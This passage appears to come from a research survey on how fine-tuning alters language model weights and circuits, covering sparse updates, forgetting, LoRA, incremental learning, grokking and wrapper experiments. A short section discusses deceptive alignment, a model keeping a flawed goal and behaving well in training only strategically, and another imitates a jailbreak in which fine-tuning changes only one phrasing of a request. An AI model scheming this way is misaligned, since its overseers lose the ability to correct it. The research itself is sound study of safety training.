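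Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured the effect again with a method suited to bfloat16. They found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and most of the difference vanished when they raised the learning rate. They also compared five models that others had trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. In a separate experiment, they rearranged the inside of some layers without altering what the layers computed, and the overlap in those layers fell to the level expected by chance. The structure of the pretrained network evidently influences where training makes visible changes.

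It is harder to tell what these weights were doing before training. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, which would fit the idea that training builds beside the main mechanisms. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) report evidence that points the other way. They ranked weights by how sensitive the model's outputs were to each one before training. Of the 1% of weights with the largest gradients, nearly half were also in the most sensitive 1%. On a mathematics task, training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights gave 85% of the improvement from training them all.

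If the outputs are already sensitive to a weight, that weight is in use, so changing it looks more like amplifying or revising an existing circuit than adding a new one. The two findings may be partly compatible, because a count of visibly changed weights favours small weights, which need smaller updates for the change to survive rounding.

The optimizer also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics by reinforcement learning. AdamW changed about 10% of the stored weights and plain gradient descent about 0.01%, with nearly equal average scores. The model could therefore learn the task without changing most of the weights that AdamW changed. The researchers suspect that Adam enlarges tiny steps that rounding would otherwise erase.

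### Staying close in outputs

The size of a weight update is a poor predictor of what a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged the old abilities much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

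In one small experiment, researchers took a network pretrained on digits and clothing, trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Curves based on the size of the weight change explained 34–58% of the variation in forgetting. A curve based on KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the old model π₀ and the new model π on the new task, explained 96%. In language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

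One proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its original behaviour than supervised fine-tuning does is that it samples the model's own responses and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 50% of the time, another correct answer B 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If training removes only the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model will give A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5% of the time. The divergence of the trained model π from the original model π₀, KL(π ‖ π₀), is then ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on B alone would also make the model always right, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

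Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). This mirrors the result for the linear layer, with distance between outputs in place of distance between weights. Reinforcement learning is not essential for limiting forgetting. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

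Later studies only partly agree. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was moderate, at 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six models per comparison. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the original model on the new task protects old abilities only when the new data resemble the old, which could be one reason for the mixed results.

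*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. In this model, if the training target explicitly retains the old behaviour, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty disturbs it only to the extent that the two behaviours overlap, and this overlap shrinks exponentially as they move apart. Supervised fine-tuning eventually eliminates the old behaviour unless developers mix some of the old data in with the new.

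Refusal training is a hard case for this argument because it can require a large change in the model's outputs on harmful requests. If a model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, even the closest model that always refuses it has a divergence from the original of ln(100), or about 4.6, on that request. Whether the change also affects other requests again depends on what they share with the harmful ones.

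### Low rank does not guarantee a narrow effect

Developers often save memory by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the old weights W₀ and learn the update as a product of two thin matrices with inner dimension r, ΔW = BA, up to a scaling factor. The update therefore acts along at most r directions. Of all kinds of fine-tuning, LoRA should be the most likely to add a small part beside an intact network, because the old weights are still there and subtracting ΔW restores the base model.

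*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the strongest directions of the weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, slightly adjusted directions that the base model already had. LoRA often introduced strong directions, called intruder dimensions, that were unlike any in the base model.

These new directions also affected other tasks. In a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on mathematics, the researchers reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but it caused more at high learning rates. When the researchers trained a model on six tasks in a row, performance on the earlier tasks also fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.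 An update that adds new directions can therefore still interfere with how the model handles unrelated text.

Full fine-tuning sometimes changes the old directions more. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning rotated the strongest directions considerably more than reinforcement learning did. Two models trained by preference optimization resembled the reinforcement-learning ones. The stages of safety training may therefore differ in how much they change the old directions, even when they produce similar refusals.

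Without LoRA, updates are rarely low-rank in the strict sense. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) and Shenfeld and colleagues both found that nearly every update had full or almost full rank. This is consistent with the one-layer derivation, in which a single input produces an update along one direction, because thousands of different inputs can together produce an update that spans every direction. Even a full-rank update can have most of its size along a few directions.

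*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) measured this with the stable rank, which counts an update's directions in proportion to their strength. Between steps 400 and 2,800 of supervised fine-tuning, the median stable rank rose from about 15 to 28, and the share of unchanged weights fell from 43% to 29%. In on-policy distillation, where a model learns from a teacher's assessment of its own responses, the stable rank stayed between 6 and 7. The distillation run used different data and lasted only 150 steps, so the comparison is uneven, but the update in the supervised run did spread as training continued.

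The theory gives good reason to expect small changes from light fine-tuning on a task the model can nearly do already. Those changes are narrow only if the training inputs also share little with the model's other inputs. If they share a lot, even a small update can change behaviour far beyond the training data.

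## Whether training accumulates simple circuits or merges them

A small weight update can build a new mechanism or alter an old one, so we can't infer from its size which of these gradient descent favours. Most of the theory on this question is about networks trained from scratch. In some results, training adds new circuits one after another and leaves earlier ones in place. Other results suggest that circuits serving many inputs outgrow those serving few, and sometimes replace them.

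### Learning one feature at a time

Suppose one layer detects a feature with weight u and the next layer uses it with weight v, so that the feature contributes u · v to the output. The slope of the loss with respect to u is then proportional to v, and the slope with respect to v is proportional to u. If both weights start at a tiny value α, neither can grow quickly until the other has grown. At time t, both are about

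α · e^(gt)

where g measures how much the feature would help. They reach a size of 1 only at about t = ln(1/α) / g.

With α = 0.0001, the network learns a feature with g = 1 at about t = 9.2. At that moment, a feature half as useful (g = 0.5) has weights of only 0.01 and contributes 0.0001 to the output. The network learns it at about t = 18.4. The loss therefore drops sharply twice, each time after a nearly level plateau. On each plateau, the network is close to a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, or incremental learning.

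Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved a version of it for transformers. Two matrix products describe an attention head. One determines which tokens the head attends to, and the other determines what it copies from them. Across all heads, at most one of these products gains rank in each stage of training, and its rank rises by at most one. The proof relies on strong assumptions: diagonal weight matrices, tiny starting weights, infinitely small steps, and training of the attention weights alone.

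The same researchers then trained ordinary vision transformers and the language model GPT-2 with Adam, without those assumptions. They tracked the difference between the current and initial attention weights. The stable rank of this difference rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. In the vision transformers, the effect was clearer when the initial weights were smaller.

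A rising rank shows that training keeps opening up new directions, but not that earlier mechanisms stay unchanged. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) examined individual attention heads in single-layer transformers trained to predict tokens that depended on three groups of earlier positions, of differing importance. All three heads first attended to the most important group. Then one head moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and later another moved to the third. In the paper's mathematical analysis of a simplified version, heads that have already specialized stay fixed while a free head moves on.

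This is close to what the shallow-safety argument requires, but the heads were not fully independent. A head moving to a new pattern still reads partly from the old positions, which adds an unwanted term to the output. The heads that remain on the old pattern temporarily learn the opposite term and cancel it. The stages also depended on the three groups differing in importance. When all three mattered equally, the network learned one and then the other two together.

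Even the simplest models don't only add. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, work through an example with two input features whose best weights are −0.2 and 2. Training from tiny weights passes through these points:

| Stage | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first jump | 0.2 | 0 |
| After the second jump | 0 | 1.6 |
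| End | −0.2 | 2 |

The features are correlated, so the network at first uses feature 1 as a proxy for feature 2. Once it has learned feature 2, it stops using feature 1, and later uses it again with the opposite sign. So an early shortcut can disappear when the network learns a better feature.

Language models also show signs of learning in stages. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, cites findings that these models learn a subnetwork for bigrams (which word tends to follow which) early in training, and that their predictions resemble longer word patterns only later. It also suggests that networks may learn simple patterns first just because those patterns tend to be frequent.

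### The low-hanging fruit prior

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 essay, extends this picture to neural networks in general. It argues that because gradient descent follows whatever direction lowers the loss now, it should tend to produce a collection of shallow circuits rather than one elegant algorithm, even when the algorithm is simpler overall.

The essay compares two circuits that each need 10 parameters set correctly with a single circuit that needs 20. If every parameter could take only two values, trial and error would take at most 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 tries to find the two small circuits one after the other, and up to 1,048,576 to find the large one. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so these numbers exaggerate the difference. The comparison also assumes that each small circuit lowers the loss by itself. If the loss falls only once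 all 20 parameters are right, gradient descent can't learn the circuit one half at a time.

To test the idea, the researchers made images that each combined a handwritten digit with a pattern carrying the same label, so a network could classify them using either one. The network learned a circuit for each, at comparable rates. When the researchers moved the weights in a direction that disabled one circuit, the other kept working almost as well, though the network's overall loss was about ten times higher than with both circuits working.

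A calculation in the essay shows why adding a second circuit still lowers the loss. Suppose each circuit is certain about 90% of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest. It is then right 91% of the time, and its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the two circuits fail on unrelated images, both fail only 1% of the time, and the combined loss is about 0.023. By the same reasoning, a model that already refuses most of its training requests through one mechanism would still lower its loss by learning another. Safety training might then produce several partial mechanisms, and removing one would not bring back all of the old behaviour.

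The essay also reports that in a network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), circuits formed in sequence, but often two or three appeared at once or very close together. A purely greedy search should instead produce them one by one at random intervals. The essay adds that new circuits may overwrite old ones when a network runs short of weights.

### Why shared mechanisms can learn faster

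In some experiments, learning features one at a time favours shared mechanisms over separate ones. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied networks with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Each kind had its own weights, but every signal passed through the same hidden layer. They trained each kind of input with only four kinds of output, for 28 of the 49 possible combinations. The weights for each kind of input were therefore trained on four combinations, and the hidden layer on all 28.

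As a result, the hidden layer learned faster, and the network developed one representation that all the inputs shared. It then handled the 21 untrained combinations perfectly. Saxe and colleagues describe training as a race between pathways, where pathways that serve more tasks get more training and tend to finish first. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks with ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron. These networks tended to learn representations that were structured and reusable but not strictly modular, and this tendency was stronger in networks with more contexts to handle or more layers.

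The outcome can depend on the optimizer. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on a similar routing task with plain stochastic gradient descent and with a simplified form of Muon, an optimizer used for models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon makes an update equally strong in all its directions, so weak features grow as fast as strong ones and the network learns them together. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one trained with gradient descent, which learned the features one by one, found the common structure and handled unseen combinations correctly. The one trained with simplified Muon in effect memorized each trained combination separately.

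"Gradient descent accumulates circuits" can mean that it learns circuits one after another or that it keeps them separate, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Results from one optimizer also may not hold for another, although Yüksel and colleagues found that attention heads specialized in the same order under the different optimizers they tried.

### The general-circuits hypothesis and grokking

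Pope reached a similar view to Saxe and colleagues from a different starting point. Suppose a network has to memorize two examples. It could use two attention heads, each recognizing one example and producing its answer, or one head that handles both. Training strengthens a single-purpose head only on its own example, and every other example may degrade it. The combined head is strengthened twice as often because both examples reinforce it. Pope argued that shallow circuits form more easily, but general ones are more durable and eventually dominate. By "general" he means correct on many training examples, which doesn't guarantee success on new ones.

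Pope's main evidence was grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training data and only much later becomes accurate on examples it has never seen. He explained the delay as a long series of mergers, each combining several shallow circuits into a more general one. In the experiment he discussed, accuracy on new examples climbed over about 770,000 steps, roughly three quarters of the run. He argued that the change should have been quick if training had produced a complete solution by chance.

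Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought the network finds one simple, correct solution more or less at once and then strengthens it slowly, because memorization has already made the loss and its gradients tiny. If so, a much higher learning rate should speed up the change once it has begun. Another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase shortened the transition from about 1,700 steps to 150. In Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase made the network generalize fully sooner, but after a tenfold increase, accuracy on new examples rose for a while without ever becoming perfect. On a harder task, Lieberum found that raising the rate never helped. Shah concluded, "no, you can't just 10x the learning rate once grokking starts".

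The experiments settled little about grokking, but the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Shah thought shallow circuits probably combine into more general ones in most neural networks. He considered grokking a special case, where a task has only two solutions and nothing in between.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, later developed a more precise account. It relies on weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights:

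total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while a general circuit, which does the actual arithmetic, needs the same weights however many examples there are. The general circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical dataset size. The network memorizes first because that is faster, and weight decay then shifts strength from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

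This account implied that the process should also run backwards, and it did. The researchers trained a small transformer on every example of modular addition until it was perfect, then continued training on a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining examples fell to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking. The general circuit already answered every example in the subset correctly, but memorizing them took smaller weights. Training clearly changed the general circuit, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether the circuit was gone or only too weak to determine the answer. The account is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly.

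### Editing a goal or building a new one

A similar disagreement arose in a debate about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model has goals of its own and behaves well in training only to protect them. Suppose developers train a model to follow instructions within ethical limits, but it learns a slightly wrong version of that goal. When the error lowers its score, training could either correct the goal or build a second, more accurate concept of what the developers want, which the model would follow for strategic reasons while keeping its flawed goal. One side argued that correction is much easier because each small correction improves the score immediately, whereas a small piece of a new concept improves nothing until the rest is there.

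The product example supports this reasoning. If a new mechanism needs two parts and both are near zero, the gradient on each is small, while the gradient on a weight in a working mechanism can be large from the start. But this favours correcting the existing goal only when it is close to the right one. Slightly adjusting an unrelated goal may not help at all. The other side of the debate also objected that human ratings contain systematic errors, so training might steer the model towards whatever earns high ratings.

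This argument is about goals, which nobody can yet read reliably from a network's weights, and neither side had an experiment to settle it. If it also holds for refusals, safety training is less likely to build a second detector for harmful requests when pretraining has already produced a usable one. Safety training would instead adjust the existing detector, which could affect everything else that relies on it.

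### Whether plain training produces modules

Even if training adds a circuit, that circuit may be tightly coupled to the others. In several experiments, networks became modular only when researchers added conditions that favored modularity.

The classic demonstration, *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. It evolved small networks to decide whether an eight-pixel image had a certain kind of object on both its left and right halves. The sensible design checks each half separately and then combines the answers. None of the networks selected only for accuracy separated the two halves, but 56% did when selection also penalized connections, and a standard modularity score rose from 0.18 to 0.42. Networks evolved with the penalty also adapted faster when the task changed to finding an object on either half,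 needing a median of 3 generations instead of 65. Many accurate networks are not modular, so selecting for accuracy alone does not favor the modular ones.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found much the same with gradient descent. They trained a network on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Ordinary training mixed the four functions in the early layers and separated them in later ones. Adding noise of constant size to the neurons during training made no difference, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity split the network into four modules. Too much of this noise hurt accuracy.

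Constant noise failed, and in the simple case the researchers could solve, it has the same effect as weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights. That sum stays the same when a network rotates its signals so that each neuron carries a mixture of them. Weight decay can therefore favour an efficient circuit over a wasteful one, as in grokking, without pushing the network to keep two useful circuits separate.

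Unlike a squared penalty, a penalty on the absolute size of weights pushes many of them all the way to zero. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five related arithmetic rules and scored how specialized the important weights in each layer were to a single rule. After 5,000 passes through the data, the score for the deepest of three layers was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong absolute-size penalty. The first layer stayed largely shared among the rules. A squared penalty of the same nominal strength produced larger, less specialized groups of weights.

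Language-model developers commonly use weight decay, the option less favorable to modularity in this comparison. But Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two largely separate adders without any special pressure, and Han and colleagues found functional modules in large language models, where something in the data or the architecture may favor them. The safest reading is that gradient descent can produce modules but doesn't do so reliably, so we can't infer that a safety mechanism is loosely coupled just because training added it late.

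### What changes when training starts from a trained network

Most of this theory assumes that training starts from small random weights, but fine-tuning starts from a trained model. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that even for small initial weights, nobody has yet proved that saddle-to-saddle dynamics continue throughout training, especially in deeper networks.

Starting from a trained network can change the outcome. In the earlier example of a feature that contributes u · v, u could be the strength of a detector for harmful requests, and v could link that detector to a refusal. If pretraining has already raised u to 1, the slope with respect to v is large from the first step, so there is no plateau even if v starts at zero. A second detector with both weights at 0.0001 would still be negligible by the time the first had brought the loss down. The same equations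 that produce one new circuit after another in a fresh network therefore produce reuse in a trained one, provided that pretraining built something useful. Otherwise, the network has to build the missing parts, and the theory of incremental learning may apply again.

Larger starting weights also tend to move training towards the kernel regime, where many components change slightly at once and gradient descent ends near the solution closest to where it started, so there may be no distinct stages. Boix-Adserà and colleagues noticed that their low-rank changes resembled the updates that LoRA imposes on fine-tuned models, but left the connection open. In Yüksel and colleagues' experiments, all the heads began without a function. A pretrained model has far fewer idle heads, and giving a head a new pattern could disturb whatever it did before.

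Ungrokking does start from a trained network, and a narrow dataset displaced a general mechanism in that case. But short fine-tuning gives weight decay much less time to act. AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient update. With a learning rate η of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, an unused weight loses only about 1% of its size in 10,000 steps. Weight decay would barely affect an old ability in that time, although gradients from the new data still could.

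## What fine-tuning does to a capability the model already has

Fine-tuning can leave a model's existing circuits intact, make the model use them more, or rebuild them. Experiments have produced all three results, and theory alone doesn't settle which will happen. Much depends on how useful the old capability is for the new task and how large the training steps are.

### The wrapper experiments

Jain and colleagues gave the wrapper idea its precise form. They divide a prompt into an instruction, which determines the ability the model should use, and the data x that the ability works on. A model has a capability f if, for every prompt with that instruction, a linear formula can read f(x) from the activations of some layer. The result need not reach the output. Fine-tuning can therefore leave f alone and add a later step g, so that the model computes

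(g ∘ f)(x) = g(f(x))

The capability is strongly relevant to the new task if some such g gives correct answers on the whole task, and weakly relevant if it does so only on the fine-tuning examples. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same tone, recognizing the review's sentiment is strongly relevant, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant because it fails on phrases like "definitely not bad". The researchers call g a wrapper when the capability is weakly relevant, and they could often trace the wrapper to a few components in the later half of the model.

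To study this, the researchers needed models whose capabilities they knew. For some experiments they used Tracr, which translates a hand-written program into transformer weights. For others they trained a transformer with about 3 million weights on strings generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules for producing sequences of letters. This transformer's tasks included counting how often a given letter occurs in the last 40 positions of a string. In the main experiment, almost all of the model's training examples for counting used the letter a, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to count b.

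They also planted a shortcut. Some or all of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more b than a, so on those strings a model could get the right answer by counting a's as before (f) and adding 1 (g(n) = n + 1). This gives the correct answer, 6, for a string with 5 a's and 6 b's, but it gives 4 instead of 7 for a string with 3 a's and 7 b's.

When every fine-tuning string had this pattern, the models took the shortcut. After 10,000 steps they were right on nearly all new strings with the pattern and almost none of those without it. The table gives their accuracy on strings without the pattern, which was 27% before fine-tuning. The lower learning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the higher one was a tenth.

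| Fine-tuning strings with the pattern | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 9% | 86% |
| 50% | 24% | 98% |
| None | 52% | almost 100% |

At the higher rate, the model learned to count b's properly even when only a fifth of the strings ruled out the shortcut. At the lower rate it did not, and it learned only half the task even when no string allowed the shortcut.

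A model that could already count b's was less vulnerable to the shortcut, but it still lost accuracy. One that had practised on b in 30% of its counting examples started at 99.9% accuracy. After 10,000 steps on strings that all had the pattern, its accuracy on strings without the pattern was 74% at the lower learning rate and 20% at the higher one. Counting correctly and using the shortcut gave the same loss on the training strings, so training did not favour the correct method.

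### Whether the old count survived

After training on the shortcut, the models usually failed when asked to count a's. To find out whether they had lost the ability, Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting. At the lower learning rate, setting 5 to 15 neurons to zero restored counting, while accuracy on the new task fell. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. The researchers chose these parts because removing them would help, but deleting a few neurons can hardly create a counter from nothing, so most of the old mechanism must have survived.

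Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's in most cases. They did noticeably worse only when the researchers combined the higher learning rate with a weakly relevant capability.

The relearning results are more mixed. A control model that had learned to count b's took about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's for the first time. Models with a strongly relevant capability relearned to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps, or 78–98% fewer. Those with a weakly relevant capability needed about 3,000 steps, a third fewer than the control, even though this is the case where wrappers form. Step counts probably understate the difference, because the control succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

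In these experiments, the models lost the old ability as a side effect of learning something else. Safety training targets unwanted behaviour directly, so Jain and colleagues also trained models to answer with the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. This made the old answer wrong on every training example. These models still relearned to count a's about as quickly as the others had, and probes could still find the number of a's.

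The researchers then built a small imitation of a jailbreak. They pretrained a model with three interchangeable symbols for "count", but used only one of them when fine-tuning it to count b's. Afterward, the model failed to count a's when the prompt contained the fine-tuned symbol but counted them perfectly when it contained either of the others, so fine-tuning had changed the response to only one form of the request. The effect appeared only if b had been common enough in pretraining. The other two symbols had always appeared with a, which made them easier to separate from the new task than two phrasings of an ordinary request would be.

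To test a more realistic case, the researchers trained language models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories labelled with features such as dialogue or a plot twist. They then tried to train the models to stop writing twists. The most effective method they tried was training on stories without twists that were paired with the "twist" instruction. Afterwards, they retrained these models on stories with twists, along with a control model that had never seen any, and used a classifier to detect twists in the stories the models wrote. The first row below is for the higher learning rate.

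| Retraining steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists never seen | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models began at the same level, but the one that had once written twists recovered much faster. These percentages are rough because each probably represents about 16 stories, as nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth. The loss on stories with twists is firmer evidence. In the retrained models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

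### When training does alter the old computation

In the same study, the old mechanism clearly did not survive in some cases. In a compiled model that counted a's, fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate on strings without the shortcut made an attention head attend to b's as well as a's, and the old count was recoverable. At a learning rate ten times higher, the model learned to count b's perfectly, but brief retraining no longer restored its ability to count a's. When every string allowed the shortcut, the head still attended to a's even at the highest learning rate.

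Another compiled model first sorted the letters in a string and then read off the fifth largest. The researchers fine-tuned it to report a letter at a different rank, which requires changing only the reading step. At the lowest of four learning rates, training changed the reading step and left the sorting intact, and the model reached 91% accuracy. Training at the next two rates damaged the sorting, and accuracy was only 29% and 53%. At the highest rate, accuracy was 99% even though the sorting was again damaged, so the model must have learned another way to do the task.

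Gradient descent can therefore revise or destroy a mechanism even when a small adjustment would be enough. The particular rates don't carry over to language models, because compiled models have unusually sparse weights and these were trained with a different optimizer. But the results show that "fine-tuning adds a wrapper" holds only for gentle fine-tuning, which developers don't always use.

### Using the same circuit better

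A model can also improve by making better use of a circuit it already has. The 72 attention heads that let Llama-7B keep track of objects in boxes still did most of this tracking after the model was fine-tuned on arithmetic. Prakash and colleagues also worked out how the circuit works. Given a list of boxes and a question about one of them, some heads find where that box appears in the list. Others carry this position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to look up the object and copy its name.

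They established this by swapping activations between prompts. In one example, the model reads that the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and has to say what Box X contains. The researchers replaced the activations of the position-carrying heads with those from a prompt that had a different list and asked about the third box. The model then tended to answer "cross", the third object in its own list. The heads had therefore transferred a position in the list, not a box label or an object's name.

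The same groups of heads did the same jobs in all three fine-tuned models, one trained on conversations and two on arithmetic, with LoRA and without. The heads that fetch the object had become better at it. Copying these heads' outputs from a model trained on arithmetic into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This doesn't prove that training changed those heads, because copied outputs can also reflect changes in earlier weights, as they did in Sun and colleagues' study.

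The result also comes from a favourable case. Llama-7B could already do the task two thirds of the time, and the arithmetic data contained no questions about boxes, so training did not directly reward building a new mechanism for them. The finding mainly suggests that an existing circuit can improve as a by-product of training on something else.

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) later used amplification deliberately in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. They compared a model's correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problem and located the word where the incorrect one went wrong. They then searched for heads and neurons that made the better word more likely when their outputs were doubled, and trained only those parts for at most 50 steps. Accuracy rose by up to 11.4%, in some cases with changes to as little as 1.59% of the components, and general knowledge scores hardly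 changed. Amplification can therefore be enough to produce a sizeable improvement, though ordinary fine-tuning can change every component and may work differently.

Other studies of developers' usual training methods support the same conclusion. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization made models better at relying on the text in their context, largely by reusing mechanisms they already had. It also cites a case in which preference optimization bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it, which is closer to a wrapper.

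### New connections between old parts

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* studied tasks that models did badly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little existing capability to amplify. Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, at first correctly answered 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, 19% of least common multiple problems and 16% of number sequences. Fine-tuning raised these scores to about 80–90%.

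The study describes a circuit as a network of nodes (attention heads and MLP layers) and edges (the connections along which one node affects another). It scored each edge by estimating how much the model's output would change if the signal along that edge came from a slightly different problem, and kept the top 5%. Even a model that gets most answers wrong has such a circuit, because the method looks for whatever produces the model's answers, right or wrong. The study then measured how much the circuit changed between n + 1 successive checkpoints:

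Δ = (1/n) · Σ (number changed from one checkpoint to the next) / (number in the first circuit)

Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle ones, and the earliest layers changed little. The pattern was similar with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and in two larger models from other families. This looks like revision, because most of the nodes stayed in the circuit but the connections between them changed.

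However, the comparison between nodes and edges is weaker than it looks. Pythia-1.4B has about 400 heads and MLP layers, and 5% of its possible connections is several thousand edges. A typical node therefore has many edges in the circuit and stays in the circuit even if most of those edges change. An edge can also enter or leave because a small change in its score moved it across the cut-off.

A second experiment also suggests that the changed edges matter. The researchers gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers where edges had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this raised accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random and 78.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable weights.

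Even here, it seems training can build a new skill largely from old circuits by adding new connections between them. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which it had previously solved only 0.9%. Of the 100 most important edges in the resulting circuit, 69 were also among the top 100 in a combination of the separate circuits for addition or subtraction and for multiplication or division. By comparison, the circuits for addition or subtraction and for number sequences shared 42.

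### Which circuits survive reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but developers also use reinforcement learning, which tends to cause less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* examines whether reinforcement learning also preserves circuits better. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer science questions. It used supervised fine-tuning first, then continued training the resulting model with reinforcement learning. At each stage, it searched for the attention heads that determine the answers to chemistry questions.

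| Model | Heads in the circuit | Original circuit still present | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 of 576 | 100% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column, which is not from the study, shows the overlap we would expect if each later circuit were the same number of heads chosen at random. The circuits are so large that chance would preserve about half of the original one. Relative to that baseline, supervised fine-tuning preserved very little of the original circuit, and reinforcement learning clearly preserved more. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so some heads that had dropped out of the circuit apparently came back.

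The amount of training mattered as much as the method. The two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit while the models were still fairly weak on the science questions, but a gap emerged between them as performance improved, reaching 15.8 percentage points at the highest scores. Neither method mainly changed the heads that had mattered most to the original model, since the correlation between a head's importance and the change in its role was close to zero for both.

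The study found less forgetting after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model's outputs on unrelated benchmarks further from the original model's. This may still be compatible with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that divergence in outputs explained most of the forgetting, because they measured that divergence on the new task.

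The study's evidence linking circuits to forgetting is also indirect, because it examines circuits for chemistry questions, while the forgotten abilities include common-sense reasoning and programming. The study covers only one model and doesn't analyze MLP layers, so it gives reason to expect a difference between the two training methods but not a reliable estimate of its size.

### Whether the changes sit near the output

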